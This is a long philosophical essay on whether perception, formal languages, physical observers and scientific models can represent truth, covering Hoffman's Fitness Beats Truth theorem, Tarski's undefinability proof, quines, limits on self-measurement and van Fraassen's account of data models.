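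An animal that keeps the amounts in order needs three sensations to match the one in the third row. An animal with three sensations still does better by ignoring the order. If it groups the pools as {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4}, it earns 4.00, which is as much as it would earn by perceiving the exact amount and the most any animal can earn. Blackwell's theorem implies that extra distinctions never lower the best available payoff if making them uses no resources. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, confirm this for four states by listing every way to group them. Real nervous systems use energy, so an animal might do better without a distinction it hardly needs.

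Martínez reconstructs a richer version of Hoffman's model. An animal chooses among three resources using four ranked signals, and the payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at the middle of the range. The best signals that preserve the order of the quantities earn 0.48 on average, and the best signals of any kind earn 0.67. Most of that gap comes from requiring the animal always to choose the highest-ranked signal. An animal with only three ordered signals, for low, middling and high, would earn about 0.62 if it could prefer the middle one.

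### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, try to prove something more general. In their model, the world is in some state w, with a known prior probability. The animal receives a sensation x, one of n possible sensations. A payoff function f gives each world state a value of zero or more for a particular kind of animal, in a particular condition, doing a particular thing. Two strategies compete:

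- *Truth* works out the most probable world state for each sensation on offer, looks up the payoffs of those states, and chooses the sensation whose state has the highest payoff.
- *Fitness-only* works out the average payoff for each sensation, F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w|x), and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensations, A and B:

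| | Chance of causing A | Chance of causing B | Share of all food | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/7 | 20 |
| Food 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/7 | 4 |
| Food 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/7 | 3 |

Something that causes A is most likely food 2 (probability 9/13), and something that causes B is most likely food 3 (probability 3/5). Truth compares only the payoffs of these two foods, 4 and 3, so it takes A and ignores the one-in-five chance that B comes from the food worth 20. Fitness-only compares the average payoffs, which are 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so it takes B.

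In the full model, two animals take turns to choose territories, and the second chooses from what the first has left. If Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth against both kinds of opponent, and strictly better against at least one, it eventually takes over a very large population. According to the theorem, if the payoff function and the prior probabilities are picked at random from all the possible ones, the probability that this happens is at least

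(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This is 1/2 for five sensations, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for 101. For three or fewer, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof starts from the fact that Fitness-only chooses the sensation with the highest average payoff, so no other rule can have a higher one. Truth can at best match it by choosing the same sensation, and whenever the two choices differ, Fitness-only does better against both kinds of opponent. Prakash and colleagues then work out how often the two choices coincide. They count n ways for this to happen, divide by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories, and get 2/(n − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

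### Payoffs picked at random

The counting step in the manuscript of the proof is wrong because the n(n − 1)/2 pairs are pairs of *different* territories, which leaves out the n cases where both strategies choose the same one. With two sensations, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2. The two choices would coincide with probability 1/n if they were independent and every sensation were equally likely to be chosen. Fitness-only would then win more often than the bound requires.

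The choices aren't independent, because both depend on the same payoffs. If each sensation has only one possible cause, the most probable state is the only state, so the two strategies always agree, however many sensations there are. They also agree in the pool example when the sensations are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Whichever amount is treated as most likely within each group, Truth assigns the middle group a payoff of 6 and the others no more than 2. So a payoff that peaks in the middle isn't enough to make Truth lose.

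The Truth strategy loses when payoffs vary erratically among the states behind a single sensation. Prakash and colleagues allow for this by permitting almost any payoff function, even one that is continuous nowhere. Real payoffs are rarely so erratic. A pool with slightly more water is usually about as good to drink from, so the payoff of the most likely state will be close to the average for that sensation. Even if the two strategies then choose differently, the difference in payoff will be small, and the theorem only bounds how often Fitness-only wins, not by how much.

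This objection applies to the theorem itself, because the bound has no meaning without some assumption about how likely different payoff functions are. According to Martínez, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor had already objected in 2014 that Hoffman's group had no good reason to assume so little connection between payoffs and the structure of the world. Prakash and colleagues reply that payoffs which rise and then fall must be common, because animals need moderate amounts of things like water, salt and oxygen. That is a good reason to doubt that payoffs always rise with quantity, but a smooth curve with a peak in the middle is very different from a random function.

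*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, has a similar weakness, because its calculation treats all possible payoff functions as equally likely. The paper finds that the share of payoff functions that preserve a structure in the world, such as the order of a set of quantities, approaches zero as the number of states grows. For example, six different payoffs can be assigned to six pools in 720 ways, and the payoffs steadily rise or steadily fall in only two of them.

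### What "truth" means in the theorem

Even if the bound is correct, it may not show much about perception. Animals using either strategy receive the same sensations through the same senses, so neither perceives more accurately. The Truth strategy then keeps only the most probable state, while Fitness-only uses the probabilities of all the states, so one could say that Fitness-only makes fuller use of the truth. Similarly, a farmer who carries an umbrella when there is a 30% chance of rain is taking a less probable state into account, not rejecting the truth in favour of usefulness.

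Prakash and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that standard models of vision select the most probable scene. They acknowledge that other Bayesian models use other estimates, depending on how bad different errors are, but they focus on the most probable scene because it has the best chance of being exactly right. The theorem is evidence against the idea that animals should commit to a single best guess before deciding what to do, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that evolved senses carry accurate information.

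*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, since evolution by definition favours whatever improves fitness. It also points out that the theorem doesn't show how to find the features that matter. These criticisms don't invalidate the mathematics, but they make the result less surprising.

### Animals with more than one task

Each payoff function in the theorem covers a single activity. Martínez's counterexample gives an animal two payoff functions. The animal is loosely modelled on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. The payoff peaks at a weak odour on dark trees and at a strong one on light trees. The beetle sees the bark's colour, but its sense of smell can send only one of four signals. The best signals that preserve the order of the odours give a payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best signals that don't preserve it.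 The ordered signals do better once the two peaks are more than about one standard deviation apart.

This is because the nose has only part of the relevant information. Whether a strong odour is good or bad depends on the colour of the bark, so it is best for the nose to signal the strength of the odour and for the beetle to decide once it knows the colour. The comparison is a little unfair, because in Martínez's calculation only the beetle with ordered signals takes the bark into account when it chooses, and part of its advantage must come from that.

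The pool example gives the same result more simply. Suppose the animal sometimes needs the deeper of two pools to hide in. Its sensations for {3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6} are then useless, because the average depth is 3.5 units in both groups. An animal that distinguishes {1, 2} from {3, 4, 5, 6} gets an average depth of 4.17 units. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* describes a related argument that Anderson made in 2015. An animal trying to keep its body in balance has to know whether it has too much or too little of something, because a sensation that means only "bad" doesn't show which way to adjust.

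Dalla Riva also describes simulations by Berke and colleagues, in which the fittest animals perceived the world accurately if they had several tasks and the same senses for all of them. Dalla Riva turns this into a theorem. For any two world states, let

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over all tasks of [f(w₁) − f(w₂)]²

where more frequent or important tasks get more weight. For drinking, pools of 2 and 5 units have the same payoff, so σ² is 0 and an animal loses nothing by confusing them. If one task in ten is to find deep water, and the payoff there is simply the depth, σ² becomes 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. Dalla Riva proves that an animal with enough sensations does best to separate every pair of states for which σ² is above zero, and can merge the rest at no cost. With a single task, this allows the kind of merging that Hoffman's group describes. With more tasks, the number of distinctions worth keeping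 can only grow or stay the same.

When an animal has fewer sensations than there are states to distinguish, a grouping that keeps less information can be the best compromise. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compare groupings on three tasks, choosing the best response separately for each task. Splitting four states into two pairs keeps 1 bit of information and gives 100% accuracy on one task but 50% on the other two. Separating one state from the other three keeps only 0.81 bits but gives 75% accuracy on all three tasks.

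The original theorem concerns one task at a time, so none of this refutes it, but it weakens the case for applying the theorem to real animals. Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh had considered in 2012 whether serving many payoff functions would make perception more truthful. They saw no reason why it should, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Dalla Riva's answer partly supports them, since evolution still doesn't favor distinctions that never affect any task. The result also doesn't depend on which sensation stands for which state, so it shows that an animal's sensations distinguish the right things, but not that they resemble those things. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which covers bees and bats, goes further and argues that vision requires a true internal model of the world.

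Changing environments raise a similar problem, and Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, criticize Hoffman's model for neglecting them. Prakash and colleagues reply that the theorem holds at every moment, whatever the payoff function is. But this assumes that an animal using the Fitness-only strategy knows the new payoffs at once and can calculate new averages, which requires the probabilities of the world states behind each sensation. An animal that had kept only the old averages could not calculate the new ones.

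### Using evolution to cast doubt on perception

In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Hoffman and Prakash draw a much stronger conclusion than the theorem. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon is useful even though there is no blue rectangular file inside the computer. According to their *interface theory of perception*, something in the world makes people see a lion, but it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. They consider space, time and neurons parts of the human interface too.

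The argument begins with animals competing for food and territory. If all of these are only icons, it is unclear what the theory of evolution describes or why anyone should believe it. A commentary published by the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, calls the thesis self-contradictory. Another critic, Hummel, objected that if the theory is true, nobody can ever know it. Hoffman and colleagues reply, in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that no scientific theory can ever be proved true. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because this theory would discredit much of its own evidence, while most theories only go beyond theirs.

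A better defence is that the theorem needs only an abstract form of Darwinism, in which things that copy themselves vary in how well they do. The proof doesn't require the world states to be arrangements of objects in space. This defence succeeds for the theorem, since the mathematics doesn't depend on whether any animals exist. It works less well for the conclusion about human beings, which also requires that human senses evolved by natural selection and that the payoffs were of the right kind. The evidence for those claims comes from fossils, breeding experiments and DNA, which people know about through their senses.

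Hoffman and colleagues could also present the argument as a *reductio*, which makes an assumption to show that it leads to trouble. The abstract of the published *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* fits this reading, because it begins by supposing that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. A *reductio* could avoid self-contradiction, but it shows only that at least one of its assumptions is false. The false assumption could be that perception tracks the world, that payoffs are random, that each animal has a single task, or that an accurate perceiver must settle on one best guess. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later paper defending Hoffman's view, describes the belief that true perceptions are fitter as "flatly contradicted by the mathematics of evolution itself". But whether true perceptions are fitter depends mathematically on the payoffs and the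 senses, and in the pool example no animal does better than one that perceives the exact amount of water.

Lorenz's argument avoids this difficulty. He uses human science to find gaps in a shrew's picture of the world and infers that the human picture probably has gaps too. Someone can accept that and still rely on the science that revealed the shrew's limits, while staying ready to correct it. But anyone who decides that shrews and the ground they run on are only icons needs another reason to believe in natural selection.

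## Formal languages that cannot define their own truth

Lorenz could find gaps in a water shrew's picture of the world because he had a fuller picture to compare it with. It is harder to settle whether anyone could assess all of a system's representations using only that system, because it is rarely clear what would count as doing so. Logicians have made the question exact for formal languages, which have precise rules for what is a sentence. In a 1933 work, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski answered it for arithmetic by proving that no formula in the language of whole-number arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language.

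### Turning sentences into numbers

The language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and equality, along with variables and logical words such as "not", "and" and "for every". All of its sentences are about numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every sentence a number, which let the language refer to sentences as well.

For example, let 11 stand for the symbol 0, 12 for the stroke ′ that means "the next number", and 13 for the equals sign. The true sentence 0 = 0 then has the number 111311, and the false sentence 0′ = 0, which means one equals zero, has the number 11121311. Facts about the symbols become facts about digits. For instance, a sentence starts with the symbol 0 if its number starts with 11. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the number of a sentence A.

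The most important operation is substitution. If A(x) is a formula with a gap marked x, such as "x is even", anyone can mechanically replace x with the numeral for a number n to get the sentence A(n). The matching operation on numbers, sub(⌜A(x)⌝, n), takes the formula's number and n, and gives the number of that sentence. Addition and multiplication are enough to define sub.

### Tarski's proof

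Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some formula T(x) does pick out the numbers of the true sentences. Then for every sentence A,

T(⌜A⌝) if and only if A

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives a recipe for a self-referring sentence, which leads to a contradiction here in four steps:

1. Let B(x) be the formula "not T(sub(x, x))". It holds of a number x if the formula numbered x becomes an untrue sentence when its own number fills the gap.
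2. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a number. Call it k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is "not T(sub(k, k))".
4. By definition, sub(k, k) is the number of the sentence made by putting k into the formula numbered k. That sentence is B(k), which is D. So D holds if and only if T(⌜D⌝) does not.

But the assumption about T implies that D holds if and only if T(⌜D⌝) does. D would therefore be true if and only if it was not true, so no such formula T exists.

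D is a version of the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true", without the word "this". Instead, it contains k and a rule for calculating D's own number from k. It doesn't contain the number itself, which would take far more strokes to write out than D has symbols.

Many logicians find the recipe for D easy to check but hard to understand. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi, 2020) collects their complaints, including Vann McGee's that it has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone", and outlines a proof that avoids the recipe. If there were a truth formula, one could use it to write a formula meaning "x is the least number that no formula of fewer than N symbols defines". Such a number exists because only finitely many formulas are that short. If the main part of the new formula has ℓ symbols and N is 6ℓ, the whole formula has 5ℓ + 24 symbols, which is fewer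 than N when ℓ is above 24. The new formula would then define a number that no formula of fewer than N symbols can define, which is a contradiction, so there is no truth formula.

The theorem doesn't apply to every theory of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes several that are complete and decidable, meaning that they prove or refute every sentence in their language and that an algorithm can tell which. One covers the addition of whole numbers without multiplication. An algorithm could go through its sentences in order, giving the next even number to each true one and the next odd number to each false one. The formula "x is even" would then define truth. This language is too weak to define substitution under that numbering, so nobody can build D. No algorithm can sort the true sentences of full arithmetic from the false ones. A numbering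 that put the truths on even numbers would require identifying them first, which would just move the definition of truth into the translation map.

Tarski's theorem also shows that truth and proof are different. A computer can check whether a string of symbols is a proof from given axioms, so arithmetic has a formula for "provable". Since it has no formula for "true", the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones, and any such set of axioms that proves only truths must leave some truths out. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that takes it as an axiom, as the encyclopedia's entry on Gödel points out, so the theorem doesn't imply that some truths are beyond all proof.

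### Judging arithmetic from a richer language

Tarski avoided this problem by defining truth for one language, the *object language*, in another, the *metalanguage*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* gives the example of defining truth for German in English. The definition should imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white, and it should imply a corresponding statement for every other German sentence. Tarski called this requirement Convention T.

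A finite list of such statements cannot cover a language with infinitely many sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski instead started from a relation called *satisfaction*, which holds between a formula and a choice of objects for its variables. For example, the choice x = 4 satisfies "x is even". Rules then define satisfaction for longer formulas in terms of shorter ones. A choice satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies both F and G, and it satisfies "for every x, F" if it still satisfies F whatever object is chosen for x. A sentence with no free variables is true if every choice satisfies it.

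These rules explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, so they don't yet define the word without using it. Tarski's method therefore says that a choice of values for the variables satisfies a formula if some relation obeys all the rules and holds between the two. Arithmetic can't express this definition, because the relation is an infinite collection of pairs and the variables of arithmetic range only over single numbers. Set theory has variables for infinite collections, so it can define truth for arithmetic. It can't define truth for set theory, and mathematicians usually do that informally in English.

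This fits the method of comparison, with arithmetic as the object system and set theory as the canonical one, but unlike in the earlier cases, the canonical system provides no independent evidence of which sentences are true. A surveyor's measurements can show that a street map is wrong because the surveyor didn't take them from the map. Tarski required the metalanguage to contain a copy of the object language. His definition implies that "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4, so someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic will also make mistakes in applying the definition. The richer language does provide a distinction that arithmetic can't express.

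### Truth one level at a time

A second way around the problem stays within arithmetic. Logicians sort sentences by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". They don't count phrases with a fixed limit, such as "for every number below 1,000", because a computer can check those case by case. "There is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" is at the first level, because checking any given number takes only a finite calculation. "There is a number above which there are no twin primes" is at the second, because checking a given number means checking every number above it.

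For each level n, arithmetic has a formula Trueₙ(x) that holds of exactly the true sentences at that level. At the first level, the formula means roughly "there are numbers that make the rest of the sentence true when calculated". The encyclopedia's entry on Tarski describes the version that Azriel Levy developed for set theory, and the same methods work for arithmetic.

The liar sentence causes no contradiction here. Running the recipe with Trueₙ in place of T gives a sentence Dₙ that holds if and only if Trueₙ(⌜Dₙ⌝) does not. The negation turns each "there is" into "for every", which takes Dₙ out of level n. Trueₙ holds only of sentences at its own level, so it doesn't hold of Dₙ, and Dₙ is therefore true. The truth formula for the next level does hold of Dₙ.

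Every sentence of arithmetic belongs to some level, so any given sentence or finite collection of sentences has a truth formula. By Tarski's theorem, no single formula covers all the levels. This is a precise example of the difference between local and global assessment.

The partial definitions are also useful in proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms. For each finite set of these axioms, Peano arithmetic can prove that the set never leads to a contradiction. The proof uses a truth formula for a high enough level to show that the axioms in the set are true and that nothing false follows from them. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove this about all its axioms together.

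### Kripke's partial truth

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke instead let a language contain its own truth predicate, on condition that some sentences are neither true nor false.

At the start, it is undecided for every sentence whether the word "true" applies to it, so any sentence whose value depends on that word has no value. Ordinary arithmetic sentences already have their values. In the next round, "true" applies to "2 + 2 = 4" and fails to apply to "2 + 2 = 5", which gives a value to sentences such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true". The round after that gives values to sentences about those sentences. Kripke's rules for logical words ensure that no later round overturns an earlier result. For example, "A and B" is false as soon as one part is false, whatever value the other part gets later. After infinitely many rounds, the values stop changing, and "A is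 true" then has the same status as A for every sentence A.

The liar sentence never gets a truth value. The sentence "this sentence is true" does not get one in this construction either, because the truth of each sentence depends only on itself. Kripke's theory is compatible with Tarski's theorem, which concerns predicates that are either true or false of every sentence.

Nobody can report the outcome in Kripke's language itself. The liar sentence has no truth value, so it isn't true. But in that language, "the liar sentence is not true" is equivalent to the liar sentence, so it has no value either. Kripke had to use a metalanguage to say that the liar sentence isn't true. Some familiar logical laws also fail. If D is the liar sentence, "D or not D" has no value, and neither does the general claim that every sentence is either true or not true. The theory still gives a good account of how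 people can call each other's remarks true without keeping track of levels.

### Programs that print their own code

A tempting explanation for Tarski's theorem is that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. A map of England spread out on English ground should show the map, which should show the map on the map, and so on for ever. Computer programs show that this explanation is wrong. Consider this instruction:

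Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself. Programmers can write a program that prints its own source code in any ordinary programming language, and they call it a *quine*, after the philosopher. The program avoids a regress by using one piece of text twice, first as instructions to carry out and then as text to copy. D uses the number k in much the same way.

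*A Reunion of Godel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) gives another proof of Tarski's theorem, using a result by Stephen Kleene that lets programmers write programs that refer to their own code number. Suppose again that arithmetic had a truth formula, and that programs could consult it. The complexity of a number is the smallest code number of any program that prints it. Kleene's result then allows a program, with code number c, that finds and prints the first number whose complexity is greater than c. Such a number must exist, since only finitely many programs have code numbers up to c. But program c prints it, so its complexity is at most c, which is a contradiction. Arithmetic therefore has no truth formula. Tarski's theorem is compatible with a program having a complete description of itself, since this proof relies on such a program.

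Having a program's code is also different from knowing what the program will do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Many individual programs, including quines, are still easy to understand, because the theorem only limits general methods. Code also leaves out the current contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. A program can save a copy of those contents and examine it, but by then the copy describes a past state.

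### Observers inside the system they observe

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a similar limit for physical observers, which is that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's changes involve chance.

The classical case doesn't need a paradox. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) traces it to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole. Suppose the observer consists of three switches, and the rest of the system is one lamp. The whole has 16 possible states and the observer has only eight, so some different states of the whole must leave the observer in the same state. The same kind of loss occurs when the newspaper prints "wet" for both rain and snow. The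 argument depends on all 16 states being possible. If a law of nature made one switch always match the lamp, the whole would have only eight possible states, and the observer could tell them all apart.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses an argument closer to Tarski's to argue that no observer can perfectly check whether its own observations of some property are perfect. According to Aerts, an observer that correctly reported "my observations are imperfect" would have made a perfect observation, which contradicts the report. The argument seems to confuse observing something well with knowing how well one observes it. A witness who rightly admits to poor eyesight still can't see well. Aerts accepts that a second observer could check the first, and compares this to using a stronger formal system, though the second observer would then need checking too.

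Even full access to one's own state may not help much. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, studied observers made of classical particles that follow deterministic laws. Each observer has a record, the part of its state that carries its information, and learns about an object by interacting with it. If the record is the observer's entire state, but the observer starts with only partial information about that state, it can learn at most half of the object's variables. It might learn a particle's position but not its momentum, much as in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although nothing in the model is quantum. If measurements must give the same result when repeated, some limit remains even for observers with complete access to their own state. These limits come from the physics of the interaction and the information available at the start. A record alone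 also doesn't determine what the observer knows, because interpreting it requires knowing what interaction took place. Gonda and colleagues treat that knowledge as background, so their observers have a translation map without having to work it out.

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) makes the broadest claims. It considers any finite system that exchanges information with its surroundings only through a boundary, where the boundary holds far less information than the system and there is no quantum entanglement across it. To interpret what arrives, the system needs standards of comparison, as someone measuring a table needs a metre stick, and these standards are physical parts of the system. The main theorem is that a system can't use any of its standards to determine how complex that standard, or any of its others,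 is or what output it gives for every input. No part of a system can do this for another part either.

The proof is a counting argument. Building a standard takes more bits than the standard can read, so it can't measure itself. A system could still contain a correct figure, since 20 bits are enough to write down any number up to a million, but it couldn't establish that figure with that standard. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have models of themselves, but deny that a system could build or test such a model from its own observations alone.

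Fields and colleagues derive the theorem for classical systems from an older result by Edward Moore that no finite series of tests can settle what a sealed box does. A box that has beeped at each of a thousand presses may contain a counter that will silence it at the next. That is correct, but it sets a standard for "determine" that no scientific law based on a finite number of observations could meet. They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", or largely made up, and expect neural networks to invent explanations of their own behaviour as people do. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It shows that a self-model can't be complete and certain, but the model can still be mostly right. The theorem applies equally to outside observers, so it gives no reason to think that people know themselves less well than others know them.

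### Finding errors from inside

Despite these results, if a set of axioms leads to a contradiction, a computer that works through every possible proof from those axioms will eventually find it. Gödel's second theorem concerns the case where there is no contradiction but the axioms can't prove this. Mathematicians can often establish it by other means.

Tarski's theorem provides a way to find an error in any formula proposed as a definition of truth for arithmetic. The recipe for D produces a particular sentence that the formula gets wrong. A logician can add an exception for that sentence, but the recipe will then produce another sentence that the corrected formula gets wrong. Each exception improves the formula, though the process never ends.

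Applying Tarski's theorem to human knowledge requires further premises. What people know would have to amount to a set of sentences in one fixed and exact language, with enough arithmetic to define substitution and with ordinary logic holding throughout. "Assessing" that knowledge would have to mean having a single predicate that applies to all the true sentences and no others. All of these premises are doubtful. People's beliefs are partly in pictures and skills, their words are vague, and they add new words when the old ones are inadequate. Quine's view that nobody can step outside every conceptual scheme therefore doesn't follow from Tarski's theorem. It would need a separate defence even if every language could define its own truth, because such a definition would only specify what makes a sentence true, and people would still have to find out which sentences were true.

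## Scientific models checked against data

Scientists learn which claims about the world are true largely by testing models against data. In such a test, the model is the object system and the data are the canonical system. But data are also a representation, made by people who decided what to record and how to clean the results. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's match with data shows anything about the world they represent.

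In *Representation* (2006), Bas van Fraassen discusses a model of the growing deer population around Princeton, New Jersey. Ecologists can't compare the model with the herd directly, so they compare its figures with a graph based on counts of deer. Philosophers call such a graph or table a *data model*, to distinguish it from the raw counts.

### How counts become a data model

Suppose a forest contains 100 deer, and the herd grows by 20% a year. Observers walk the same paths each year and count the deer they see. The deer gradually learn to avoid the paths, so the observers miss more of them.

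| Year | Deer in the forest | Share seen | Deer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 75% | 90 |
| 3 | 144 | 70% | 101 |

A model in which the herd grows by 12% a year fits the counts almost perfectly but understates the herd's growth. Nobody could discover this error from the counts alone. But suppose ecologists had put collars on 50 of the deer, all of which survived. The observers would see about 40 collared deer in the first year and 35 in the third. Dividing each year's count by the share of collared deer seen that year gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 and 101 ÷ 0.7 = 144, the true herd sizes. This correction requires a second set of records and assumes that collared deer are as easy to see as the others.

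Smoothing the data adds further assumptions. In van Fraassen's example, physicists shine light through two slits, so faintly that spots appear on a screen one at a time. They divide the screen into small areas and record the proportion of spots in each, first with both slits open and then with each slit open alone. They then replace the three sets of proportions with three probability functions. These functions are partly predictions, since later spots might not fit them. The physicists test their theories only after this step. A theory fails the test if it implies that the two-slit pattern is a mixture of the two single-slit patterns.

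### The loss of reality objection

Many philosophers say a model fits its target if the two have the same structure, meaning that some rule pairs their elements and preserves the relations between them. Stating such a rule requires specifying the elements on both sides, but the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1920 that in physics only the mathematical side comes already defined. Both tests above therefore compare one mathematical object with another.

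A herd of deer can be divided into animals, families, age groups or the deer in each square kilometre, and van Fraassen argues that choosing one of these divisions is already a way of representing the herd. This counts against the reply that a herd has parts which stand in relations to each other. He considers the idea that nature has its own correct divisions, but regards it as a postulate made only to rescue the argument.

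A critic can therefore object that scientists never compare theories with the phenomena, only with descriptions of them. *Scientific Representation and Realism* (Ghins, 2011) reports that van Fraassen named this the Loss of Reality objection in a 2008 book and wrote that an empiricist "must absolutely answer" it.

Van Fraassen's answer depends on who is using the graph. Suppose an ecologist shows that a model fits her graph of a deer herd, and someone asks whether it also fits the herd. According to van Fraassen, she can't treat this as a separate question while the graph is her own account of the herd. If she said the model fits the graph but might not fit the herd, she would in effect be saying that the herd is growing in a certain way but that, for all she knows, it isn't.

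This resembles Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" could be true, since people are sometimes wrong about the weather, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Van Fraassen calls the equivalence between fitting the graph and fitting the deer a *pragmatic tautology*, meaning it could logically be false but the person using the graph can't deny it. He agrees that fitting the deer differs from fitting somebody's description of them, and that the two coincide only for the people whose description it is.

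This makes it unclear what to say about things nobody has described. In *Users, Structures, and Representation*, Frisch defends an account like van Fraassen's against the worry that a theory would apply only to phenomena someone has already modelled. Van Fraassen's example, as Ghins explains, is a colony of bacteria that lived in Antarctica long ago. His answer is that a theory is adequate to the colony if one of the theory's models fits the measurements people could have made. That seems reasonable, but the results of those measurements would have depended on the bacteria, not on anyone's graph. The answer for the bacteria therefore relies on facts about the world in a way that the answer for the deer was meant to avoid.

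### Representing without believing

James Nguyen (2016), in *On the pragmatic equivalence between representing data and phenomena*, sets out van Fraassen's argument. To get a prediction from a model, an ecologist studying a herd has to place it somewhere among the populations the model allows, for instance by entering a starting number. She uses data to do this, and so represents the herd as having a certain size, which commits her to believing that it does. She would therefore contradict herself if she accepted that the model fits the data but doubted that it fits the herd.

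Nguyen argues that representing something a certain way doesn't require believing it is that way. A cartoonist who draws Margaret Thatcher with horns and a tail represents her as draconian, but may know almost nothing about her, or may be a loyal Conservative who needs the money. Unlike asserting that Thatcher was draconian, drawing her that way doesn't commit the cartoonist to believing it.

Van Fraassen could instead start from the premise that the ecologist takes her data to be accurate. Nguyen accepts that this would commit the ecologist to a belief, but says she can use the model without taking her data to be accurate. The ecologist might enter a low figure for the deer's fitness just to see what would happen under a council that favoured culling. Climate scientists likewise run models on the RCP2.6 scenario although, according to Nguyen, nobody believes that emissions will fall as fast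 as it requires.

Nguyen's criticism is right about models that people use to explore possibilities. It has less force when someone is testing a model, because rejecting a model for not fitting the data relies on the data being roughly right. Even then, belief comes in degrees. The ecologist can treat her graph as the best account of the herd she has and still suspect that the deer are getting harder to see. She can consistently say "my best estimate is 101, but it may be too low", and that doubt is a good reason to start putting collars on deer.

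Nguyen also argues that van Fraassen confuses two questions, whether a model represents the deer accurately and whether it represents them at all. A curve that rises by 12% a year could equally describe a savings account. Someone can deny that the curve is about deer without contradicting any belief about deer, just as someone can deny that a caricature of David Cameron depicts Thatcher without taking a view of her character. Nguyen thinks it absurd to conclude that models represent only data. The standard model of particle physics is about particles, and photographs of their tracks are evidence for it.

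Ghins tries to reconnect models with reality through simple judgements about real things. To model a desktop, for example, a person picks out some of its visible properties, such as the lengths of its sides, then measures them and fits a geometrical theory to the results. The model is informative about the desktop only if judgements such as "the desktop is four-sided" are true, and the desktop itself makes them true. Ghins believes in this correspondence between judgements and things mainly because people discover their mistakes. Someone may judge that a tower is round, then look more closely and find that it is square.

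In the forest, the corresponding judgement would be "that is a deer". If the animals were really goats, the count would be wrong however well the model fitted it. But this judgement is also a description, and a closer look or a DNA test could overturn it. Ghins has probably found only a description that nobody currently has reason to doubt, though that is enough for ecology.

### Describing a system before modelling it

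*Learning to Represent* (Wallace 2024) examines a more general version of the problem, which is that nobody seems able to explain how a model represents a system without already having another way to describe that system. The equation for a simple oscillator applies to both a pendulum and an electric circuit. To explain that x is the pendulum's angle, a physicist must already have the idea of that angle. Intending the equation to be about a pendulum isn't enough, because the physicist still has to say which symbol stands for which feature.

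Many philosophers conclude that mathematical models depend on an earlier description in words. Wallace agrees that this is circular but doesn't think the circle is vicious, or that the earlier description has to be verbal. Physicists had no description of the quark–gluon plasma, an extremely hot form of matter, before they developed the mathematics for it. Words raise the same difficulty, because telling someone that "Schnee" means snow helps only if they already know what "snow" means.

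Wallace compares learning a theory to learning a language. Beginners translate into a language they know, and later stop needing to. A student of general relativity starts from Newton's model of the solar system and learns that one solution of Einstein's equations gives nearly the same orbits with a small correction. Eventually the student can use the new theory directly and sees Newton's as an approximation to it. The student understands the theory if they use it correctly, as judged by other competent users.

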